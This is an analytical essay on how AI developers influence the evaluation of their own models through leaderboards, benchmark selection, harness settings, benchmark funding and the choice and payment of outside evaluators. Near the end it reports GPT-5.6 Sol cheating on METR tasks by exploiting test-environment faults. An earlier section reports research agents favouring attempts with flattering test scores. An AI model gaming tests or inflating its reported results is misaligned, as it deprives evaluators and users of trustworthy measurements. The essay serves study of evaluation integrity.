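Arena's current rules, in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, restrict the leaderboard to models that are available worldwide and come directly from their developers. The April rules had a sentence that let the provider of a public model choose its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request, but the current rules omit it. A developer could have used the system prompt to tailor a model's answers to Arena's voters without changing the model itself.

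Arena still lets providers test multiple variants and still shares the results only with them. It has not adopted Singh and colleagues' main recommendation, that it publish every score, or their suggested limit on private variants, such as three at a time. Readers can now see whether a score is preliminary, but they still can't see how many variants the developer chose from.

A developer can reduce the problem without waiting for new rules by choosing its variant on one set of votes, reporting a score based only on votes collected afterwards, and saying how many variants it tested. The score would then not be inflated by picking a variant that got lucky in the first set of votes, though it could still reflect how well the variant suits Arena's users in particular.

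### Ranking companies that pay

Since September 2025, Arena has sold a service called AI Evaluations to businesses and to the developers it ranks. The service analyzes how a model performs with Arena's users. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's annualized revenue reached $100 million in June 2026, more than triple its level in December 2025. This income is not guaranteed, because customers pay for what they use and can buy less if they are dissatisfied.

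On October 8, 2026, Arena announced a $200 million investment at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January. Arena also released an Alignment Index at the same time, intended to measure how far models depart from human values in real use, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

Arena's index checks whether models take actions nobody asked for, attribute statements or facts to the wrong source, or falsely claim to have finished a task. In the first results, several OpenAI models ranked near the top, Claude Opus 5.5 came sixth and Claude Fable ninth, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report. Arena presents the index as a response to the weakness of fixed tests, which stop working once a model recognizes that it is being tested. It also says the world needs a neutral third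 party to check how models behave.

Some people doubt that Arena can be neutral about its own customers. TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks* raises this concern in its title and reports Arena's response that it has "structural neutrality". When it first took outside investment in 2025, the company, then called LMArena, also promised to always be neutral and open.

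The way the site works partly supports this answer. Arena's staff do not cast the votes, and voters don't know which company's model wrote each response. Arena publishes the code for its calculations, so it could not easily add points to a customer's score without leaving a trace in the data it releases. Payment alone is therefore not evidence that a ranking is biased. OpenAI's good results on the Alignment Index are not evidence of bias either, since honest testing could have produced the same order.

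However, Arena makes decisions that could help a customer without changing any vote. It decides how many private variants it has capacity for, how often a model appears in battles, when to retire a model, when a preliminary score has enough new votes, and what its new indexes measure. A pattern of these decisions favoring customers would be evidence of favoritism. For example, paying developers might get more private tests than others that asked for the same number, or their scores might lose the preliminary label after fewer votes. Without a list of customers and a record of private tests, an outsider cannot confirm or rule out favoritism.

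A developer could also gain from paying even if Arena treats everyone alike. Arena says in the FAQ that its evaluations help customers shape and improve their future products. Detailed information about what Arena's users like can help a developer fix real faults or tune a model to those users, and either would raise the developer's score.

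## Choosing which benchmarks to report and how to run them

In a launch announcement, the developer decides how to compare its new model with others, whereas on a leaderboard such as Arena the operator decides. The announcement usually includes a table with the new model in one column, some rivals in the others and a benchmark in each row. The developer can change how it compares the models from row to row.

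### What goes into one row

Developers choose which benchmarks to report, including some of their own. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 listed a score of 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI gave no results for other companies' models and did not describe the tasks. The answers to an internal benchmark are less likely to have leaked, but nobody outside the company can check the score.

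A model's score also depends on which of a benchmark's tasks are run. According to its page *SWE-bench Verified*, the research organization Epoch AI runs only 484 of the 500 tasks in the coding benchmark of that name, because those are the ones it has validated on its own systems. That is a sensible reason, but it leaves the full score uncertain. If a model solves 387 of the 484 tasks, or 80%, its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 77.4% to 80.6%. Smaller subsets can distort results more. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) tested whether a random selection of tasks ranks models in the same order as the full benchmark. It usually came close, but in the worst case, on a benchmark called SciCode, the rank correlation was −0.19, so the subset's ranking was almost unrelated to the full one.

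On coding and computer-use benchmarks, the model works through a harness, a program that gives it instructions and tools, limits its time and decides when to retry. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) cites the researchers who built the SWE-agent harness and raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 10.7 percentage points without changing the model.

The developer also decides how many attempts to allow. Suppose a model always solves 40% of the tasks, never solves another 30%, and solves each of the remaining 30% half the time. With one attempt per task, it scores 55% on average. If the developer allows four attempts and counts a task as solved when any of them succeeds, the score rises to 68%. Both figures are accurate, but it is misleading to list the four-attempt score next to a rival's single-attempt score.

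The scoring rule can also affect how models rank. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) found that on SWE-fficiency, which tests whether AI agents can make software run faster, a few tasks with small speedups could account for most of the score. A model could therefore rank low because of a few bad failures.

Finally, the developer picks which rival models to compare against, and the benchmark may already put some of them at a disadvantage. *Benchmarking is Broken* gives the example of Humanity's Last Exam, whose organizers kept only questions that five models had all failed. Suppose models A and B can each answer half of a large pool of questions, and A's successes are unrelated to B's. On a test of only the questions that B failed, A would score about 50% and B would score zero.

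### Four launches in one week

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all launched models within a week around the start of September 2026. Marie compared their tables and methodology pages and found different scores for the same model on the same benchmark:

| Benchmark | Model | Anthropic's table | Meta's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | Claude Opus 5 | 75.4% | 68.3% |
| AutomationBench | Claude Opus 5 | 26.9% | 50.3% |
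| AutomationBench | GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 46.7% |

Anthropic and Meta both ranked Opus 5 above GPT-5.6 Sol on AutomationBench, by 7.3 and 3.6 points respectively. But a reader who took Opus 5's score from Anthropic and Sol's from Meta would put Sol almost 20 points ahead. Marie attributes such large gaps to differences in the benchmark version, harness, tools, budget or scoring, but the companies disclosed too little to show which mattered most.

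Companies combine scores from different sources. Google took Opus 5's 75.4% on OSWorld 2.0 from Anthropic's announcement, and Meta drew on its own tests, official leaderboards and other developers' publications. OpenAI's table repeated whole rows from Anthropic's. Marie doesn't object to reusing a published score if the source is named and the conditions match, since a developer that tests a rival's model itself might run it badly. But a developer may spend weeks finding the best settings for its own new model and then compare it with an older or lower-effort result for a rival.

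On DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, the launch figures were 75.4% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, 74.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 73.7% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 67.4% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. These figures don't reliably rank the models, because the test conditions differed and the companies only partly disclosed them. By contrast, *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, describes running every model with the same setup. A uniform setup can still suit some models better than others, but no developer has tuned it for its own model.

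### How far selection alone can move a ranking

Researchers who forecast time series, such as monthly sales or hourly electricity use, usually test a new method on three to six datasets. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) measured how much the choice of datasets could make a method look better. They ran 13 forecasting models on 13 common datasets, ranked the models by their errors on different combinations of those datasets, and recorded each model's best rank.

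| Datasets reported | Models that could come first | Models that could reach the top three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54% | 92% |
| 4 | 46% | 77% |
| 6 | not stated in the text | 77% |

There are 715 ways to choose four datasets from the 13, and six of the 13 models could be presented as the best with the right choice. The model TCN ranked anywhere from first to last on individual datasets, but it could still come first on a well-chosen set of six. Reporting six datasets instead of three reduced by about 40% the risk of naming the wrong model as best.

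These percentages are upper limits, because they assume that someone has seen every result and picks the most flattering combination. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) shows that this kind of selection can make even a worse method look better. It took a standard way of comparing time series and made it worse by discarding the first quarter of every series. On 20 carefully chosen datasets, the worse method beat the original every time. An outsider could not have told whether someone had chosen those datasets before or after seeing the results.

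*The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) did a similar analysis with language models. SuperGLUE, then a widely used benchmark, averages scores on eight language tasks. Across the 70 possible combinations of four tasks, six of about 55 models came first at least once, and the order of the top three changed in most cases. On Long Range Arena, which tests models on long inputs, dropping a single task sometimes changed the winner. On a set of 19 image tasks, one model did best on natural photographs, another on specialist images such as medical scans, and a third on tests of spatial structure.

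A developer that chooses four of the eight SuperGLUE tasks can therefore put a good model first, but not just any model. The same is probably true of today's launch tables, because a model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on others. When models are close, though, the choice of benchmarks can decide which one ranks higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) found in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that several Claude models did better on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified than their general level predicted, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models tended to do better than predicted on GeoBench. Anthropic and Google could each look stronger by reporting the kind of test that suits their models.

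### Do models look better on the benchmarks that developers report?

Ho and colleagues also tested whether this kind of selection, or training aimed at particular benchmarks, has inflated scores across the field. They put models and benchmarks on one scale by fitting

$$\text{score}(m, b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The formula makes it possible to compare two models that took different tests.

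The researchers counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if any of eight leading developers had ever published its own model's score on it. They selected nine such benchmarks and ten that none of the eight had reported, all from 2024 or later so that the two groups would be about equally hard. They then estimated every model's capability separately from each group. To give the estimates a common reference point, they placed one benchmark in both groups, and they repeated the analysis with different shared benchmarks.

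Estimated capability was on average 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equivalent to two to three months of progress by the leading models. To test whether chance could explain this gap, Ho and colleagues split the benchmarks into two random groups, 100 times for each reference benchmark. The probability of a gap as large as the real one ranged from 10% to 37%, depending on the reference benchmark. They found no statistically significant evidence that developers optimized for benchmarks or reported them strategically.

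The test could have detected a large effect that was present in most of the reported benchmarks and favored some models more than others. It was much less likely to detect a modest one, since it used only 19 benchmarks. A modest effect could still matter because the ten most capable models were within about 0.2 units of one another, and GPT-5 was only 0.14 units ahead of o3. If one developer had inflated its scores by 0.12 units and the others had not, the ranking could have changed.

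The design would also miss some kinds of selection. It counted a benchmark as reported for every developer if any one of them reported it. If Northlake leaves out a benchmark on which its rival leads, and the rival publishes it, the test can't detect Northlake's omission. The formula also can't detect when every model's score on a benchmark rises by the same number of capability units, because the fit treats the benchmark as easier.

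Ho and colleagues narrowed the test further by leaving out models that were heavily optimized for one benchmark, including the many with special harnesses for SWE-bench Verified. Some of the scores also came from Epoch AI's own runs, which don't reflect the settings developers chose for their launch tables. Google DeepMind funded the work and employed two of the five authors, but the code is public, so anyone can repeat the test with other definitions.

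An older worry is that people learn the quirks of a test by using it repeatedly, even if nobody trains on the answers. In theory, someone who sees how each earlier model did on a test with $N$ questions can raise the score of the $i$-th model by an amount that grows with $\sqrt{i/N}$, without improving the model. In a 2019 study cited by Dehghani and colleagues, Roelofs and colleagues looked for this effect in machine learning competitions on Kaggle, where contestants reuse the same test data, and found no significant effect in competitions that asked models to sort examples into categories. This is good evidence that ordinary reuse did less harm than the theory allows. But the competitions predate today's language models, which may have seen the answers in training, and Roelofs and colleagues did not examine the choice of which test to report.

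### FrontierMath and its funder

A developer can also influence a benchmark before anyone uses it. In December 2024, OpenAI advertised its o3 model's result on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI commissioned from expert mathematicians. Branford and Kraft report that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and agreed with Epoch AI to keep their partnership secret until o3's release.

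Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it needed substantial resources to write problems of this quality and had approached several potential funders before partnering with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 questions, and has access to the questions and solutions except for a holdout set of 50. In a reply on the forum thread *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems and had supported creating a holdout set. One participant urged Epoch AI to get that agreement in writing. OpenAI denied using the problems to guide the development of o1 or o3.

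Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI had reported its result accurately. But he said Epoch AI "can't vouch for it" until it had tested the model on the holdout, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch AI was still developing the holdout at the time.

Access to the problems can help a developer even if it doesn't train on them, and none of this shows that OpenAI did. A team that has read the questions knows which areas of mathematics to train its model on and can write similar training problems. A holdout can reveal the resulting advantage only if it is large. If a model's true accuracy is about 25% on both the 250 questions that its developer has seen and the 50 that it has not, the two scores could easily differ by up to 13 points by chance. The holdout could therefore expose wholesale memorization,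 but not an advantage of five points.

Epoch AI now states on its benchmark page that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. The page also links to a conflict-of-interest statement. Readers who compared o3 with its rivals in December 2024 did not have this information.

### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified, promoted it, and later gave it up. Each task in the original SWE-bench gives a model a real bug report or change request from one of 12 open-source Python projects, and the project's own tests grade the model's fix. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these tasks, three per task, and kept 500. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) connected the benchmark to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. A model's ability to complete software tasks on its own was a key part of one of the framework's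 risk levels.

On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons.

The first was that the tests often rejected correct fixes. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers on each task, and found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. One task's tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned. Another task described one bug, but its tests covered three.

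The other reason was contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) about each task over 15 turns to test what they had memorized. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one, its written reasoning included a parameter that the tests required but the description did not mention, along with the correct software version that introduced it.

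There is reason to suspect that OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified because doing so was convenient. OpenAI gave the best score at the time as 80.9%, which Clauday's *OpenAI Just Killed SWE-bench Verified* attributes to a rival's model, Claude Opus 4.5. OpenAI also audited only tasks on which its own model had struggled. Like rerunning only low scores, this would miss faults that raise scores, such as tests that accept incomplete fixes. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks, so outsiders cannot recalculate everyone's score without the faulty tasks.

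However, the faults were real. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* flagged both of the tasks described above as seriously flawed, without using OpenAI's post. Removing the tasks it flagged raised average performance on SWE-bench Verified by 9.9% and changed the ranking of the models. Contamination inflates scores, and OpenAI reported it in its own model as well as its rivals'. OpenAI also recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9%. Pro's tasks are harder, so the drop in score cannot establish Clauday's conclusion that half of that model's apparent skill had been leakage.

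OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of Pro's 731 public tasks were broken. The company's researchers, working with AI agents, counted 200 broken tasks, while engineers who reviewed the same suspect tasks counted 249. This audit did look for tests that were too easy to pass, and the engineers considered them the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks.

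The best model had already reached 80.3% on Pro, up from 23.3% eight months earlier. If between 27% and 34% of the tasks were broken, a model that passed only the sound tasks would score at most 66% to 73%. The best model must therefore have passed many broken tasks, either because the tests were loose, it remembered the answers, or it guessed an unstated requirement.

The retraction came the same week OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, as The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports. But the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro after some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, their records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

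OpenAI had good reasons to retire SWE-bench Verified, and the evidence suggests it did so to correct a faulty measure rather than for convenience. Those reasons would have been just as good if its own model had been in the lead, but we don't know whether OpenAI would then have looked for the faults so soon. Developers could avoid that doubt by auditing benchmarks on a fixed schedule and rescoring every model on the tasks that pass the audit.

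Faulty tests also affect safety decisions, where developers have the opposite incentive. A test that rejects correct fixes lowers the scores a developer can report at launch, but it also makes the model seem further from a dangerous level of autonomy. A developer could therefore notice such a test sooner when preparing marketing than when assessing risk.

### When an AI agent picks the benchmarks

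AI agents that carry out whole research projects have to choose benchmarks too. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested whether two open-source agents would pick easy ones in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*. The researchers invented a puzzle in which a program must decide whether a row of colored shapes obeys a hidden rule, and made 20 benchmarks from it at five levels of difficulty. Each benchmark had a meaningless five-letter name, and the list was shuffled for every run. The agents had to choose four. In half of the runs they also saw the best previous score on each benchmark, which was higher on the easier ones.

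One agent, The AI Scientist v2, favored easy benchmarks when it could see the scores. With the scores visible, 47.1% of its choices came from the easiest of the five levels. Without them, it chose about evenly from all five, and the easiest level made up 18.0%. Only about a third of its 1,000 research plans in each condition named any benchmark. The other agent, Agent Laboratory, showed no preference for easy or hard benchmarks. In 82.4% of the runs in which it made a choice, it took the first four benchmarks on the list.

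In both cases, the agents chose benchmarks before testing their own methods, which is not quite the same as picking benchmarks on which those methods scored well. A high previous score is also harder to beat. The AI Scientist v2 may simply have treated high scores as a sign of a good benchmark.

Another experiment by Luo and colleagues tested something closer to evaluator shopping. Both agents compare several attempts at a project and pick one to write up. The researchers gave them five attempts to choose from, but swapped the test scores so that the attempts with the worst training and validation results had the best test results. Both agents systematically favored attempts with strong test scores, even when the other results were weak. Selecting attempts this way would inflate the scores in their papers, just as reporting the best of several variants does.

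An AI auditor that read only the finished papers detected the problems studied with 51% accuracy, about chance level. With the agents' logs and code, its accuracy rose to 74%.

### Reading a benchmark table

Readers of a launch table rarely have logs, but they can still check a good deal:

- Compare the rows with those in the developer's previous launch and in its rivals' latest ones. If the developer has dropped a benchmark that it used to report, look for an explanation and for anyone else's score on it.
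- Find out where the rivals' scores came from. The developer should say which ones it measured itself, and whether every model had the same harness, effort setting and number of attempts.
- Check that the version and number of tasks match the official benchmark. A developer that removed faulty tasks should list them and give the score both with and without them.
- Ask who paid for the benchmark, who has seen the answers, and what the developer did to check for leaks. A footnote that mentions memorization is useful only if it also says how far the score falls without the affected tasks.
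- Ignore very small leads. With 500 tasks and a score near 80%, chance alone gives each score a standard error of about 1.8 points.
- Give internal benchmarks little weight in comparisons between companies, since they usually show only that a new model beats the same company's old one.
- Look for an outside test that ran all the models in the same way. If the developer's own figure is much higher, its harness or settings may account for the difference, and a buyer who uses the model without them should expect something closer to the outside result.

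## Choosing and paying outside evaluators

Anyone can run a benchmark on a released model, but outsiders need a company's cooperation to test an unreleased one or examine how the company manages its risks. The company can therefore choose its evaluator and negotiate what that evaluator sees, how much time it gets and what it may publish.

### How an engagement works

Either the developer or the evaluator can propose an engagement. According to the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* from the nonprofit METR, a member of Anthropic's staff initiated one in which METR tested the company's systems for monitoring its AI agents. Evaluators can also test released models uninvited. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists past evaluations, marking each as a "partnership" or as having "no company involvement", and the evaluations of two models from the Chinese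 company DeepSeek have the second label. When a developer invites an evaluator, the public may learn which one it chose but is rarely told which others it passed over.

The two sides then agree on the scope. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of work, in which outside organizations run their own tests, review OpenAI's methods, or supply experts who try the model on tasks from their field. For its open model gpt-oss, OpenAI estimated how dangerous someone could make the model by retraining it. It asked outsiders to review that work instead of repeating it, because few organizations had the necessary infrastructure. It then published which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the rest. This was sensible, but reviewers who start from a developer's own evidence are less likely to notice a danger the developer never tested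 for.

The developer also decides how much access evaluators get. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* describes how Google DeepMind shared Gemini 1.0 Ultra with outside groups, apparently including the UK AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute), but left the model's safety training and filters in place. This made it hard for testers to tell what the model would do for someone who got around the safeguards.

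A developer could also get a cleaner report from a strict evaluator by allowing less time for testing. Suppose a tester has a 5% chance of finding a particular fault on any given day. The chance of finding it is about 23% in five days and 64% in twenty.

OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation, as money, free use of its models or both, though some decline it. OpenAI says that payment never depends on the results. This rules out a bonus for a favorable report, but an evaluator may still worry about whether the developer will hire it again. METR takes no money from AI companies, though it makes significant use of free access to their models. Most of its income comes from donations, and a small part comes from a contract with the European AI Office. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, is among METR's funders.

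The contract excerpts that OpenAI released require an evaluator to get written approval before publishing research from the engagement. Their definition of confidential information includes the evaluator's own work and the terms of the contract. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it lists reports by METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular that were published after such a review.

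The developer summarizes the outside evaluator's results in the system card, and the evaluator may publish a longer report. Readers often can't tell what either version omits. Sato, who works at METR, listed in a forum comment what METR's report on GPT-5 had left out: details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report to OpenAI. Sato added that none of these omissions had affected the conclusions.

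### How much control developers keep

The terms of some engagements became more favorable to evaluators during 2026. The table compares five of them.

| Engagement | Access | Payment by the developer | Developer's control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with four developers, February to March | Internal models and private information | None | No approval of the final report, but redactions and a right to leave silently |
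| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June | Model, raw reasoning and a questionnaire | None | OpenAI's approval required |
| METR and Redwood Research on the Hugging Face incident, July to August | Six days at OpenAI, with about 1,300 transcripts | None, apart from free use of models | Redaction of any non-public information |
| Accenture at Anthropic, announced in September | Comparable to an employee's | Yes | No general standards for reporting yet |
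| METR at Anthropic, announced in October | Comparable to an employee's | None, under METR's policy | No veto, but redactions in preset categories |

In June, METR had only an informal understanding that OpenAI would check METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol for confidential information and not change its conclusions. METR (2026) reported that the review had not changed any conclusion or the tone, but that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warned the public not to rely on the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

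In the earlier pilot, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had no right to approve the final report, but they could leave at any point before approving the use of their private information, and METR would not have announced their departure. A company could therefore see its private assessment before deciding whether to appear in the public one. The companies could also redact or anonymize information about themselves. METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

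Anthropic's October agreement gives it less control. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, and it can demand redactions only in narrow categories set beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, but may not reveal the redacted information.

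In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up embedded evaluation. The evaluators come from Faculty, an AI business that Accenture owns. Anthropic acknowledged that there was no settled way to fund independent evaluation, and Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding.

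Anthropic (2025) had already announced a joint business group with Accenture in December 2025, with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. Accenture therefore has a reason to want customers to trust Claude, apart from any fee for evaluating it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) rules out evaluators who own shares in the company they assess, and also treats financial and operational dependence as a threat to independence. Accenture's work with business customers may help it find faults that a research nonprofit would miss. But publishing a harsh report could damage a product that its own consultants help customers adopt.

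### The race to the bottom

If developers choose and pay their evaluators, strict evaluators may lose work to lenient ones and then relax their standards to win it back. Suppose a strict evaluator reports a serious problem in 60% of the models it tests and a lenient one in 20% of similar models. Each developer rehires its evaluator after a clean report and switches to the other after a bad one. In the long run, as many developers leave the strict evaluator as join it. If its share of the work is $s$, then

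$$0.6\,s = 0.2\,(1 - s), \qquad s = 0.25$$

The lenient evaluator ends up with three-quarters of the work. Evaluators then report problems in 30% of models, compared with 40% if they had split the work evenly. If the strict evaluator relaxes its standards until it also reports problems in 20% of models, its share of the work returns to half and the overall rate falls to 20%, even though the models are no safer than before.

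No developer in this example has to know which evaluator is lenient, or even want a lenient one. Each might believe that the evaluator that gave it a bad report was careless. If only half of the developers with bad reports switch, the outcome is the same but takes longer.

The argument depends on three conditions, which today's market only partly meets. One is that developers have a choice of evaluators. For several kinds of test they have hardly any, because few organizations have the skills and many of those specialize. METR, for example, has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on assessing severe risks. But the market is growing. Besides METR and Accenture, Anthropic was working with the biosecurity group SecureBio in October and was in early talks with several more organizations. A developer that can't find a lenient evaluator can also skip outside evaluation,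 since most of these engagements are voluntary.

Evaluators also have to differ in strictness in a way that affects developers' choices. Outsiders can hardly compare evaluators' strictness, because evaluators test different models with different access and questions. Developers know more because they see private drafts and talk to each other's former staff. As the example shows, a developer can drift toward lenient evaluators using only its own last report. Clean reports may also come from good models, so an evaluator's rate of bad findings is a poor measure of its strictness unless several evaluators have tested the same model.

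The evidence is mixed on the last condition, that buyers place little value on strictness. A developer loses money and trust if its model fails in public, so it has a reason to pay someone to find the faults beforehand, much as companies hire hackers to test their security. That reason is strongest for faults that would soon become visible, and weaker for dangers that might not cause harm for years or would mainly harm other people. If customers and officials only check whether an outside firm tested the model, a lenient report serves the developer as well as a strict one.

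METR refuses fees, which removes the simplest version of the problem, but it still needs developers to give it access. METR acknowledges that, in its pilot, the need for good relationships with developers led it to offer the silent exit and set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. It also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. METR stands by its conclusions. An evaluator might reasonably leave out a weak claim in any case, but holding only unflattering claims to that standard would be a problem.

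Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, names free access to models as one of the organization's conflicting incentives. She wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, within limits. METR's current policy excludes donations made by employees of the leading companies or at their direction.

Some evaluators depend less on access than others. On the forum LessWrong, a reader compared AI assessors to Arthur Andersen, the auditor that kept quiet about Enron's fraud. A member of the AI safety group Redwood Research, who posts as Buck, replied that the tension was "pretty concerning" but that losing official relationships with developers would set Redwood back without threatening its existence. An organization with other work and income can more easily publish something a developer dislikes.

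### What auditing and credit ratings show

Companies in other industries have shopped for favorable evaluators. *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?* (Lennox, 2000) concluded that British companies successfully did this with auditors. The study used company data to predict what report each company would have received if it had made the opposite decision about whether to switch auditors, and estimated that unfavorable reports would have been more common. Earlier studies had mostly found that companies' audit reports did not improve after a switch, but Lennox argued that this was the wrong comparison because a company in trouble may get a bad report from any auditor.

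The estimate depends on how well the statistical model predicts reports that nobody wrote, but the reasoning also applies to AI. A search for evaluators that developers dropped after a harsh report would miss a developer that keeps its evaluator because the reports are mild. Northlake, for example, rehired the firm whose last report had raised few problems.

Publishing only the best of several evaluations can inflate results even when every evaluator is honest, as happens with credit ratings. *Ratings shopping and asset complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) models a company that gets several ratings for a bond it is selling and publishes the best one. Each agency's rating is right on average. The agencies agree about simple bonds, so the company gains little by choosing, but they disagree about complex ones, and the published ratings become too high. The inflation grows with the number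 of agencies. By the formula for the best of several ratings, if three unbiased agencies' ratings differ with a standard deviation of one grade, the best is 0.85 grades too high on average, compared with only 0.17 grades if the standard deviation is a fifth of a grade.

Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2012), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, added agencies that can deliberately inflate ratings to win business. The agencies have a reason to hold back, because they risk their reputation if a highly rated bond fails. In their model, agencies inflate ratings more in boom times, when more investors take ratings at face value and failures are less likely to expose the agency. Competition between agencies can make the market less efficient because it gives issuers more opportunity to shop.

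Experts can reasonably disagree about AI evaluations, as they can about ratings of complex bonds. But there is no quick way to check an AI evaluator's judgment. An agency that rates thousands of bonds builds up a record as they pay or default, whereas a model assessed as unlikely to cause a catastrophe probably won't cause one even if the assessment was careless. Evaluators can therefore be wrong for a long time without losing their reputation.

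AI evaluators also differ from auditors and rating agencies. Large companies generally have to publish audited accounts, so a company that dismisses a strict auditor must find another, and outsiders can see the change. An AI developer can often stop using an evaluator without replacing it or telling anyone. Auditors and rating agencies issue standard opinions and grades, which makes it easy for clients to shop for a favorable one, while an AI evaluator usually writes a long report with no overall grade. The most prominent AI evaluator also takes no fees. However, an audit firm with hundreds of clients can survive losing one, while an AI evaluator that loses access to one of four or five developers loses much of what it exists to examine.

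### Whether developers have dropped strict evaluators

No published account of these engagements describes a developer dropping, avoiding or preferring an evaluator because of its findings. The closest case is a gap in METR's early work. AI Lab Watch noted that METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in the first half of 2023 but seemed to have had no special access afterwards. METR's own list of evaluations has no entries between March 2023 and August 2024, when it lists a partnership on GPT-4o. Nothing suggests that the developers withdrew because of what METR had found. They may have thought that sharing a model took too much engineering work or risked leaks, and they were not using other evaluators much either.

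The lack of known cases is weak evidence that there are none, because confidentiality would hide most of them. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) explains that for unreleased models, only the researchers directly involved may know which developer METR is working with, and they refer to the model by a code name. Under OpenAI's contract excerpts, the terms are confidential. If a developer commissioned a test of an unreleased model, received a harsh draft and hired someone else the following year, the first evaluator might be unable to publish the draft, and outsiders would have no reason to think it existed.

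A developer can also avoid evaluators altogether. Buck points out that if an assessor then scores the developer by its best guess, a developer that is doing worse than people expect benefits from staying secretive. If the assessor assumes the worst instead, developers have a reason to disclose more, but the scores no longer reflect the likely risk. When AI Lab Watch rated Google's security poorly because the company had disclosed little, some people at Google DeepMind said this made the ratings less credible.

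### Unfavorable findings that evaluators published

The evidence on the other side is better, because developers have repeatedly let evaluators publish findings that reflect badly on them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same setup, by exploiting faults in the test environment or using prohibited methods. As a result, METR could not reliably estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR published these results even though OpenAI had the right to withhold approval for the post.

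But METR's overall verdict was mild. It did not believe the model could fully automate AI research, partly because of other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared. It also found it reassuring that the misbehavior was fairly overt and that OpenAI had itself detected and reported incidents, since this suggested OpenAI would notice more serious problems. A developer has less reason to block a report that its model cheats than a recommendation against releasing it.

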